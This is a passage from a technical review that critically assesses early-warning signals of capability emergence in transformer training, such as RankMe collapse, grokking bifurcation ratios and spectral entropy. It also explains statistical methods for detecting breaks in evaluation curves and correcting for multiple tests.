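*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of these diagnostics. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting short lists, comparing numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic. Each task had three levels of difficulty, for 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often afterwards. An ability counted as acquired once accuracy stayed at 50% or above for three checkpoints in a row.

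The models acquired 142 of the 144 combinations, between steps 100 and 56,000. The smallest and largest models did not learn the hardest multiplication problems, but Billa stopped training the largest at step 18,000, and the other sizes had needed at least 43,000 steps.

The 50% mark means different things for different tasks. A model that has only learned to reply "odd" or "even" gets about half the parity questions right, so its early "acquisition" of parity may only show that it has learned the answer format. A model can't reach 50% on two-digit addition with a shortcut like this.

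RankMe, computed separately on each task's final-layer activations, fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task and model size, and then recovered. The fall was deepest in the layers nearest the output. For modular arithmetic, RankMe reached a minimum of about 2 in all six models. Billa suggests that this is the number of dimensions the task needs, because remainders can be arranged around a circle.

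Addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic, which Billa calls the hard tasks, took thousands of steps to learn, at least at the middle level of difficulty. At that level, RankMe always reached its minimum before the model learned the task. When Billa repeated the training with three seeds, this held in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and seed. A separate table, which seems to include the easier and harder levels, gives 89% rather than 100% for two of the larger models. RankMe gave no usable warning for the other five tasks, because the models generally learned them during the collapse or soon after it.

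In the larger models, a smooth score computed from the outputs usually changed before RankMe, the internal measure, reached its minimum. The log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint between its first and last values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was usually between zero and 15%. RankMe reached its minimum before the midpoint in all the hard cases for the smallest model, but in only 33%, 33% and 22% of them for the models with 7, 25 and 85 million parameters. The midpoint is hard to use as an alarm, because the final log-probability is unknown until training ends.

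Billa tested other diagnostics on the eight hard combinations that the smallest model learned. In all eight, the largest curvature of the loss and a measure of gradient diversity changed before the ability appeared, but both were noisy. On modular arithmetic, the curvature swung between 200 and 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps. The effective rank of the gradients changed beforehand in only three of the eight.

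The LLC peaked at about step 400 and then declined steadily, with no distinct event before any ability. Billa also says it rose with accuracy on modular arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with that peak because the model needed 3,200 steps to learn even the easiest level. Either way, the result is compatible with that of Hoogland and colleagues, because the LLC can mark stages in a finished run by changing when the network does, while a precursor has to change before the ability appears. Billa's model was also learning eight tasks at different times, and Billa suggests that the LLC doesn't separate them. For a detector, the LLC is more promising as confirmation that a change has occurred than as a precursor.

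Billa's probes appear to show that the models represented answers before they could give them, but for two-digit addition, a difference in scoring may explain nearly all of the evidence. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model acquired this task, a probe had 75% accuracy per character, while the model answered 43% of the problems exactly right. If errors were independent, the probe's accuracy would give 56% exact match on two-digit answers and 42% on three-digit ones, so the probe would also get only about half the problems right. The evidence from copying five digits is more convincing because the probe had 81% accuracy per character, or about 35% exact match on the same assumption, while the model scored zero. Billa acknowledges that probes score highly on some tasks even when the network is untrained, and reports no control task with random labels.

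To see whether the results carry over to language models, Billa examined three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. RankMe collapsed within the first 256 steps on all seven sets of test questions and then partly recovered. Those questions were easy for the two larger models, and Billa found no warning for any of the seven sets. On a harder test of logical deduction, Pythia-2.8B scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps, which appears to run from the recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy. Under the 50% rule from the main experiment, the gap would be about 142,000 steps.

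Billa also argues that a small model can show how a larger one's internals will develop. When Billa sorted the seven question sets by RankMe, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B gave nearly the same order at 71 of 72 checkpoints. But the order already matched at step 0, before training, so at least some of the agreement must come from the questions or the shared architecture.

### Why precedence is not prediction

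A collapse in the first 1,000 steps of every run will precede anything that happens later, so its timing alone doesn't show that it is a precursor of later abilities. In Billa's experiments, the learning-rate warm-up also ended at step 1,000 in every model. That was before any hard ability appeared at the middle level, the earliest at step 2,600, but it doesn't make the end of warm-up a precursor of abilities such as multiplication.

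The way Billa sorted the tasks into easy and hard groups makes the perfect record even less surprising. Tasks went into the hard group if the models learned them late relative to the early changes in training, so an early collapse was almost certain to come before them. The 49,000-step gap on Pythia is likewise long because the ability came late, and a user watching RankMe at step 1,000 would have had no reason to expect the ability at step 50,000 rather than step 5,000.

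An alarm carries information only if it is more common in runs that will gain the ability than in runs that will not. In terms of odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm | ability will appear) / P(alarm | ability will not appear).

If the collapse occurs in every run, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose 30% of runs eventually gain some ability. After an alarm that always goes off, the chance is still 30%. An alarm that went off in every successful run and in a tenth of the others would raise the chance to 81%.

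Billa's data include few failures from which to estimate the second probability, but those few count against RankMe. It collapsed on multiplication in the smallest model, which never learned the hardest problems. It also collapsed and recovered on logical deduction in Pythia-410M, whose accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. These two cases suggest that task-specific RankMe does not show whether a capability is coming, contrary to Billa's claim. Billa already grants that it does not show when a capability will come relative to others.

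A useful precursor should also help predict timing, with runs that show the signal earlier tending to gain the ability earlier. Billa tested something close to this by checking whether early RankMe values could predict which of two tasks the models would learn first. The predictions were right for 93% of pairs with one easy and one hard task, but no better than chance when both tasks were easy or both were hard. The measure separates tasks learned early from those learned late, which Billa's grouping had already done.

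Researchers could get better evidence from training runs designed to prevent the ability from forming. If the signal appears in those runs too, it is a false alarm. Repeating the same training recipe with several random seeds would then show whether the signal appears earlier in runs where the ability forms earlier.

### Warnings before grokking

Grokking experiments are well suited to these tests because researchers can delay or prevent the transition by changing the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters during training.

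Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attaches a clustering model to the network's activations. The clustering model learns alongside the network without affecting it. It starts with all its cluster centres at the average of the data, and it has a precision β, which is high when it expects tight clusters. Yang shows that the centres can stay together only while β is below a critical value,

β_c = 1 / λ_max,

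where λ_max is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. If that variance is 4, the critical value is 0.25. Once the bifurcation ratio β/β_c passes 1, any small displacement of the centres grows and they begin to separate.

In 15 runs on modular addition, with three seeds for each of five settings, the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps. Twelve runs later generalised, after an average of 1,250 to 38,150 steps depending on the setting. The other three, which had no weight decay, ended with the highest ratios but had not generalised when training stopped at step 50,000.

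Yang interprets the crossing as the moment when the network becomes able to generalise, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy moves in the main setting. As a warning, the crossing fails both tests, since it also occurs in the failed runs and its timing hardly varies. Yang can predict roughly when a run will generalise by adding the weight decay, because the delay is proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, but the forecast then comes from the weight decay. The comparison runs are also weak evidence, because networks with a weight decay of 0.1 needed about 147,000 steps on average to generalise and would also have looked like failures at step 50,000.

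Yang also tried the ratio as a general health check on image networks, with only one seed per condition. In two altered training runs, the ratio departed from that of the healthy run at epoch 2 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), eight epochs before accuracy did. One run ended with much worse accuracy than the healthy one and the other with better, so the early departure did not show whether accuracy would end up higher or lower. Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the data. The method has a more basic problem with language models, because the ratio on the raw activations of Pythia-160M is already above 1 at the start, which leaves no crossing to detect.

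Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use a relative of RankMe whose timing varies much more between runs. They calculate the variance of the activations along each perpendicular direction, turn these variances into shares p₁ to p_d, and compute

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d,

where d is the number of dimensions. H is 1 when the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one. Variances are proportional to squared singular values, so the two measures are not interchangeable. For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 (with the average activation already subtracted), H is 0.59. With unsquared values, as in RankMe, the same formula would give 0.88.

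One-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97 with ten seeds memorised the training examples within about 500 steps and reached 99% test accuracy after 14,360 on average. In all ten runs, H fell by more than 0.05 within a window of five measurements before the network reached that accuracy, giving an average warning of 1,020 steps. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs with such a warning extends down to 69%. On a different task, composing permutations of five objects, the same rule gave a warning in only five of ten runs.

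Truong and colleagues also report that H fell below 0.609 before generalisation in every run. But 0.609 is the average value of H at generalisation, so some runs must generalise while H is still above it. In a further set of five runs, three generalised at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654, so an alarm set at 0.609 would have been too late for them.

Their longest warning, 12,370 steps on average, comes from a formula that estimates the remaining training time from how far H is above 0.609. At the typical starting value of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, which is close to the average length of a run. An early forecast may therefore be accurate only because it is close to that average. H predicted the remaining time much better than the size of the parameters did, but the researchers did not compare it with the simplest alternative, the number of steps already taken.

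They did test whether H is sufficient, using a plain feed-forward network, which has no attention. The network memorised a smaller version of the task, and its H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold. But its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps, so the alarm would have been false for this architecture.

An intervention gives better evidence than the order of events that H matters in the transformer. During training, Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's own, which kept H from falling normally. Generalisation came about 5,000 steps later than usual. In a larger set of runs, they also kept the size of the parameters on its usual course, and the delay was about 8,300 steps among the 28 of 30 runs that generalised. The mixing may have slowed learning in other ways, as they acknowledge.

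Other signals depend on the gap between a network's largest singular values. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports that the two largest singular values of the attention matrices are nearly equal before grokking and separate when the network generalises. The theory in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) treats this separation as one direction of learning pulling away from the rest. The separation improves performance on new examples only if that direction generalises.

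*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compares grokking runs with controls that had no weight decay. The gap grew large in the grokking runs and stayed small in the controls, a contrast that Billa's and Yang's signals lack. But a small gap is also normal at the start of training, so it cannot serve as a warning by itself. The large gap appears around the time of generalisation, so it is more useful for confirming a jump, alongside the behavioural scores, than for predicting one.

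Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all such studies, researchers identified the signal after training and then traced it back through saved checkpoints. Those researchers could therefore choose the measure and its threshold already knowing the outcome, which a developer watching a live run cannot do.

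## When is a jump more than noise or smooth growth?

A jump is evidence of a regime shift only if it is too large to be noise and does not fit any smooth curve of ordinary progress. The noise comes from the choice of questions, randomness in the model's answers, and the training run.

### Error bars on a score and on a difference

If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). It measures how much the share would typically change if the tester drew another set of questions of the same kind. At 50% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. When two models answer separate sets of 200 questions, the variances of their scores add, and the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so a rise from 50% to 59% would not be significant at the 5% level.

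The tester can usually measure a gain more precisely by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose an old checkpoint gets 100 of 200 questions right and a new one gets 116. If 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, the standard error of the 8-point gain is 2.4 points, and the gain is clearly significant. If the counts were instead 56 and 40, the standard error would be 4.9 points, almost the same as the 5 points without pairing. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that on many benchmarks the paired difference is about as noisy as a single model's score. On 200 questions, that would mean a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 5.

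Some of the remaining noise comes from models giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for significance without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Miller also suggests scoring the probability of the correct answer directly where the task allows it, but advises against making the model less random for the test, because that changes the behaviour under study.

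Related questions increase the standard error of a benchmark score. If a benchmark has m questions on each text passage and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Miller found that it tripled on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from templates that each produce many versions of the same problem. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the set had ten versions each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the ten-template sets contained the true score only 51% of the time. A model that learns to solve one template may answer ten more questions correctly at once, which looks like a broad jump if the tester counts them as independent.

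The usual formula also fails at the start of an emergence curve. If a model gets 0 of 200 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though it were certain that the model could never succeed. The 95% Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0 to 1.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson and Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks. In its simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

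The noise also grows as accuracy rises toward 50%. On 200 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points at 5% accuracy and 3.5 points at 50%. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) points out that this effect alone makes benchmarks look less noisy when models score near chance. A tester who estimates the noise from the flat early part of a curve will therefore be too quick to see a break later in the curve.

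### What one training run can show

Error bars calculated from a model's answers to a set of test questions apply only to that trained model. They leave out the variation between training seeds, which adding more questions will not reduce. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), runs that differed only in their seed varied roughly twice as much as sampling error on the 1,000-question benchmark would suggest. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged training code, which estimates that a check with one seed would mistake about one in seven useless changes for an improvement.

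A tester with only one run can still get a rough idea of this variation. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters, varying the initial parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated most over the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary most between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order). On ARC Challenge, the scores of a billion-parameter model had a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints, so a 1.5-point rise on that benchmark should not be taken as a sign of anything new.

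Fluctuation at the end of a run is not evidence of whether another seed would have jumped at the same step, or at all. Zhao and colleagues found that some runs of a recipe can succeed while others fail. Timing also varied between the seeds that Baherwani and colleagues used from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia family. By contrast, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) repeated six training set-ups with three seeds each and found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point every time. Some of the disagreement may be due to different measurements, since they measured the attention of the strongest head, while Baherwani and colleagues checked the answer to one prompt.

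### A null model that allows for progress

Many tests for a break compare the data with a flat line, which is the wrong null model for a system that is learning. Suppose a score rises by exactly 2 points at each of ten checkpoints. The last five scores average 10 points more than the first five, and a test for a change in the mean gives p = 0.001, even though the scores lie on a straight line.

The null model should instead be a smooth curve f(x), where x is usually the logarithm of the training step or of model size. A power law often suits a loss, and a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, suits a score that rises from chance towards 100%. The tester then compares three descriptions of the data:

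- smooth growth: y = f(x) + noise
- a break in level at T: y = f(x) + δ·[x > T] + noise
- a break in slope at T: y = f(x) + γ·max(0, x − T) + noise

Here [x > T] is 1 after the break and 0 before it, δ is the size of the jump, and γ is the change in slope.

Rejecting one smooth curve does not establish a break. If the true curve is a gentle sigmoid and the null model is a straight line, a test with enough data will reject the line because the sigmoid bends. Aoyama and colleagues located the formation of induction heads by fitting connected straight segments and taking the first joint. This is a reasonable way to date a change that is already obvious, but it will also place a joint on a smooth curve. The tester should list the plausible smooth curves beforehand and report a break only if a model with a break improves on all of them.

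A steep sigmoid causes the opposite problem. With steepness k, a sigmoid goes from 10% to 90% of its rise over a distance of 4.4/k. If this is shorter than the gap between two checkpoints, the data cannot distinguish the sigmoid from a sudden step. A null model with unlimited steepness can therefore fit any upward jump, and the tester would never report one. The tester has to cap the steepness in advance, for example at the steepest rise in earlier runs on similar tasks, or at the rise that the smooth score predicts. Saving more checkpoints in a repeat run also helps.

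### Testing one position, then all of them

The following scores are invented. Each checkpoint has twice as much training as the one before, and the null model is a straight line.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 21 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 31 | 40 | 43 | 43 | 46 |
| Fitted line | 20.6 | 23.4 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 34.8 | 37.7 | 40.5 | 43.4 | 46.2 |
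| Running sum of score minus fit | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −4.2 | −1.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The score seems to jump after the sixth checkpoint. If the tester had a reason to expect a break there before seeing the scores, such as a change in the training data, the Chow test applies. It compares the squared errors of the two fits:

F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁)/k] / [SSE₁/(n − m)].

SSE₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and SSE₁ is the sum when the line may shift at the break. There are n checkpoints, k parameters that may change at the break, and m parameters in the model with the break. The single line gives an SSE₀ of 37.0. Allowing a shift in level gives an SSE₁ of 9.8, with k = 1 and m = 3 (a starting level, a slope and a shift), so F is 19.4. For a position chosen in advance, the 5% threshold is 5.6 and the p-value is 0.3%.

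That p-value is wrong if the tester chose the position by looking at the scores, because noise usually produces a large gap somewhere and the tester tends to pick it. The sup-F test allows for this by computing F at every permitted position and comparing the largest value with the largest values from series without a break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) tabulates the thresholds for long series. With one changing parameter, the 5% threshold is 3.79 for a single position in the middle and 8.68 for a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the series. With two changing parameters, the thresholds are 5.97 and 11.72, on a scale that corresponds to twice F. Searching closer to the ends raises the search thresholds further.

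These tables are unreliable for most emergence data. They assume long series and explanatory variables that fluctuate around a stable level, but training steps only increase. In the lecture notes *Structural Breaks* (2012), Hansen tests US GDP data from 1960 to 2011 for a break. The tables give a p-value of 0.8%, but a simulation based on the data gives 10.6%, so the evidence for a break is much weaker than the tables suggest. That series had about 200 quarterly observations, far more than a typical family of models provides.

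The sup-F test also relies on the largest value, and according to the documentation for the statistics program Stata, such tests have much less power than tests that average over positions. It is also weak near the end of a series, which is where a developer watching a live run needs it most. For that case, Hansen describes another of Andrews's tests, which compares the latest few deviations from the fit with those in every earlier window of the same length. With 40 windows, its p-values come in steps of 2.5%, so a strict significance threshold requires a long history.

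### CUSUM, PELT and BIC

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations from the null model. The last row of the invented table is an example. Under smooth growth the sum wanders around zero, while a break gives it a sharp turn. Here the sum reaches −4.2 at the sixth checkpoint and then climbs back. For live monitoring, the tester fits the null model to earlier checkpoints and updates the sum as each new score arrives:

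Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ),

where zₜ is the deviation of the new score in standard errors and κ is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. The alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. With κ = 0.5 and h = 4, a lasting rise of two standard errors adds 1.5 at each checkpoint and raises the alarm at the third.

PELT looks for any number of breaks at once. It finds the division of the series with the lowest total of errors within segments plus a penalty for each break, and it saves time by discarding positions that cannot belong to the best division. A simpler algorithm, binary segmentation, splits the series at the best single position and then repeats this on each part, which is fast but can miss the best overall division.

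The result depends heavily on the penalty and on what PELT fits within each segment. Many applications fit a constant level, which can produce false breaks when scores rise steadily. For the earlier line that rises by 2 points per checkpoint, with an assumed noise of 1 point and the common penalty 2 ln n (4.6 for ten checkpoints), PELT fits five steps of two checkpoints each and reports four false breaks. Fitting a line within each segment, or subtracting the null curve first, prevents this.

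PELT does not produce a p-value either. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, report strong emergence in emotional-support skills only if PELT, a scaling law with bends and a search for an elbow in a smooth curve all reach p < 0.01. Applying this rule to PELT requires an additional test or a simulation. All three methods also use the same noisy scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

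The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, compares two models by their errors and their number of parameters, q:

BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + q ln n.

For the invented series, the single line has a BIC of 17.7 and the broken line has a BIC of 9.0, counting the position of the break as a parameter. A lower BIC is better, so the comparison supports a break. But choosing the model with the lower BIC does not control the false alarm rate in short series. With ten checkpoints and five permitted break positions, the broken line would have the lower BIC in about a third of series that have no break.

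### The bootstrap procedure

A parametric bootstrap simulates the tester's own experiment instead of relying on published tables. The tester generates many artificial series from the null model and searches each one for a break in the same way as the real data.

1. Before looking at the scores, choose the scale, the null curve, the kind of break, the permitted positions, the significance level and the smallest effect worth reporting.
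2. Fit the null curve to the whole series.
3. Fit a broken curve at every permitted position and record the largest F.
4. Create an artificial series by adding random noise to the fitted null curve. For right-or-wrong scores, simulate the answers, keeping related questions together. Include variation between seeds if the claim is about the training recipe and not just this run.
5. Refit the null curve and repeat the whole search on the artificial series. Record its largest F.
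6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 999 times. If B artificial series include b with an F at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).
7. Report a break only if the p-value is below the chosen level and the effect is large enough.

In the invented series, we allow a jump after checkpoint 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, which leaves at least three scores on either side. The largest F is 19.4, after checkpoint 6, and none of the others exceeds 1.1. With independent, normally distributed noise, the largest F reaches 19.4 in about 16 of every 1,000 artificial series, so the p-value is about 1.6%. That is five times the p-value for a position chosen in advance, but still significant at 5%.

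The simulated 5% threshold for this design is about 12. Andrews's table gives 7.47 for a search over the middle 40% of a long series, but a tester who used that value here would report a break in about 14% of series that have none. The simulated threshold is reliable only if the simulation assumes the right noise and null curve. For example, if the true curve is a sigmoid, a p-value based on a straight line is not valid. The procedure also covers only one search of one series, so a tester who examines many series, or repeats the search after every checkpoint, needs a further correction.

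### The smallest jump worth reporting

With enough data, even a trivial jump becomes statistically significant. If each checkpoint answers a separate set of 100,000 questions, a difference of 0.6 points near 50% accuracy has a p-value below 1%. The tester therefore needs to set a minimum effect size before the test. It should exceed the ordinary variation between checkpoints and seeds, and be large enough to affect a decision. It is useful to compare a break in level with the progress expected without it. The invented series gains about 1.9 points per doubling of training on either side of the break, so the estimated jump of 6.4 points equals the gain from more than three doublings.

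The jump has a 95% interval of about 3.0 to 9.9 points. If the minimum is 5 points, the estimate meets it, but the true jump could still be smaller than 5. The tester should require the whole interval to lie above the minimum if a false alarm would be worse than a miss. Otherwise, the estimate alone may be enough to justify further tests. The interval is also somewhat optimistic, because the search picked the position where the jump looked largest. Testing new questions or another seed at the same position would give a fairer estimate.

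It is worth checking beforehand that the benchmark can detect the minimum effect. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power requires 969 independent questions, even when the models are compared question by question and their answers have no randomness. In another, the smallest difference that a 198-question benchmark can detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

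### Correlated and unevenly spaced checkpoints

Neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters, so their errors tend to be similar. If the noise at adjacent checkpoints has correlation φ, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, then n checkpoints give roughly as much information about an average as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. For example, 150 checkpoints are equivalent to about 50 independent ones when φ = 0.5. Ignoring this correlation will make a slow drift in the noise look like a break. Hansen's simulation method requires uncorrelated errors, so the tester should generate correlated noise in step 4, such as eₜ = φeₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where uₜ is a fresh random term.

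Estimating φ from the same series is difficult. A real break leaves a run of positive or negative deviations around the null curve, which looks like correlation and makes the test too cautious. Using deviations around the broken curve instead makes the test too lenient, because the search has already fitted some of the drift as part of the break. Other seeds of the same recipe, or runs known to have no break, give a better estimate.

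In an example from Wang, two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one then scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with pairing, and averaging each question's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging helps detect a lasting difference between two runs, but it spreads a sudden jump over several checkpoints and makes neighbouring averages more alike. Wang also warns that a training curve on a fixed set of questions does not show the noise from choosing those questions. The curve can be steady before and after a jump even if the jump would be much smaller on another set of questions.

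Uneven spacing between checkpoints can make a smooth curve appear to break. Pythia's checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every multiple of 1,000. An ability that improves equally with each doubling of the step count gains the same amount at each of those early checkpoints, but only about a hundredth of that amount between steps 142,000 and 143,000. If the ability is plotted by checkpoint number, the curve bends sharply where the spacing changes. The tester should fit the curve against the actual step or its logarithm, and let the noise correlation depend on the distance between checkpoints.

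### Grammar learning in an OPT model

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied two of these methods to real checkpoints. They trained a small version of OPT, a language model from Meta, on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, which covers 67 categories of grammar. Each category has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. The researchers measured the gap in perplexity between the two kinds of sentence at each checkpoint and looked for the step at which they separated. Perplexity is lower for text the model predicts better.

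Their version of CUSUM subtracts the average gap before each checkpoint from the average gap after it, and picks the checkpoint where the absolute difference is largest. They also used the Python library ruptures to run PELT or binary segmentation with a cost function that responds to any change in the distribution of the gap.

The methods often disagreed about when a change occurred. For questions that illegally move a word out of an embedded question, CUSUM put the change at step 350 and ruptures at step 9,750. For verbs that can take a causative meaning, CUSUM put it at step 30,000 and ruptures at step 8,200. Every estimate from ruptures fell between steps 3,450 and 9,750, while CUSUM put 18 of the 67 changes at step 350 and another 19 at step 20,000 or later.

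Some of those extreme estimates may come from the formula. If the gap grows along a straight line and the checkpoints are evenly spaced, the difference between the two averages is the same at every position except for noise, so noise determines where it is largest. The noise is greatest near the ends, where one of the averages uses only a few checkpoints. Standard versions of CUSUM give those positions less weight. The checkpoints in this study were also closer together early in training, which further complicates the comparison.

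Manna and colleagues describe the change points as the checkpoints where the separation became statistically significant, but they report no p-value for any of them and no comparison with smooth growth. Their significance tests compare groups of categories. Categories where the model began with the wrong preference and later corrected it had later CUSUM change points than the rest, and the overall difference between groups had a p-value of 0.06%. But the researchers defined the groups by the sign of the gap early and late in training, which partly explains the later change in that group. When they used ruptures instead of CUSUM, the group averages were close together, between about 6,200 and 7,000 steps. They chose CUSUM as their main method partly because it distinguished the groups more clearly.

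All 67 categories also come from one training run, so anything peculiar to that run could affect them all. The study is good evidence that this model formed many of its grammatical preferences early and kept them, including wrong ones in about a third of the categories, but it is weak evidence for the researchers' proposed critical phase at about steps 5,000 to 7,000. Testing for that phase would require a smooth null curve for each category, a bootstrap that accounts for the uneven checkpoints, and several more runs with different seeds.

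## How should a detector correct for the many tests it runs?

A detector that follows many tasks will report breaks that never happened unless the tester corrects for the number of tests. The tester should count the tests, merge those that address the same question, and tighten the significance threshold for the tests that remain. The count must include tests repeated during training and any analyses the tester tried and dropped.

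### Counting the family

Suppose a developer follows 40 tasks with three signals each (a thresholded score, a smooth score and an internal measurement) over 50 checkpoints. Testing every signal at every checkpoint requires 6,000 tests. At the 5% level, about 300 of them will be positive even if nothing has changed.

Running one change-point test on each series, with a bootstrap that already accounts for the search over positions, leaves 120 tests and about six false positives, which is still too many. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.8%. Reporting an event only when all three signals pass reduces the number of tests to correct for to 40, one per task, because no correction across signals is then needed.

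The family of tests contains every test that could have given the detector a positive result, including tests on tasks the developer later left out of the report. The choice of which tests to include can determine whether a result is significant. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), one gain by a Gemini model is significant after correction across the 28 planned comparisons, but not across all 40 that the researchers made.

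### Four corrections on ten p-values

The Bonferroni correction runs each of m tests at an error rate of α/m. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, at or below α, because that probability cannot exceed the sum of the tests' individual false-positive probabilities.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never reports fewer results. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

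The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported results. To keep this rate at or below α across m tests, the tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most iα/m, and reports the results ranked 1 through i. The Benjamini-Yekutieli method divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests, and so controls the rate however the tests depend on one another.

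Here are the thresholds for ten tests at the 5% level. The five p-values not shown are all above 0.2 and are not significant under any method.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
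| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| Results reported | 5 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A bootstrap needs more artificial series when the family of tests is large. For 120 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00042. With 999 artificial series, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no break could pass, however large. The tester needs at least 2,399 artificial series, and preferably several times that number.

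### Scans and declarations

Controlling the false discovery rate suits an exploratory scan for candidates, because a follow-up test can remove a false candidate, but nobody will follow up a real one that the scan missed. A detector used to publicly declare that a capability has emerged should control the family-wise error rate, since even one false claim may mislead people. A private alarm about a dangerous skill is closer to a scan, because missing the skill would do far more harm than an unnecessary check.

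The choice of correction can determine whether any results are significant. *ProactBench* (2026) tests 36 correlations between pairs of benchmark scores across 16 models. For one of its new measures, three of the six correlations with existing benchmarks remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but none do after Holm's.

The false discovery rate applies to a whole list of results and gives no assurance about any one entry. Suppose a scan reports 20 breaks, 19 in skills everyone expected to improve and one in software exploitation. If one of the 20 is false, it may well be the surprising one. The developer should therefore retest the candidates on new questions or another seed before announcing any of them. Holm's method then has to cover only the retested candidates. With four of them, the first threshold is 0.0125, compared with 0.005 for the original ten.

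### Tasks that share a model

Tests on the same model or the same questions are rarely independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of the simulations, compared with the 26.5% expected from six independent tests. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. When six small open models answered 1,497 exam questions, five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and three after.

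Dependence between tests doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes them occur in clusters. One unusual checkpoint may shift the scores on 20 tasks at once, so 20 simultaneous breaks are much weaker evidence than 20 independent ones.

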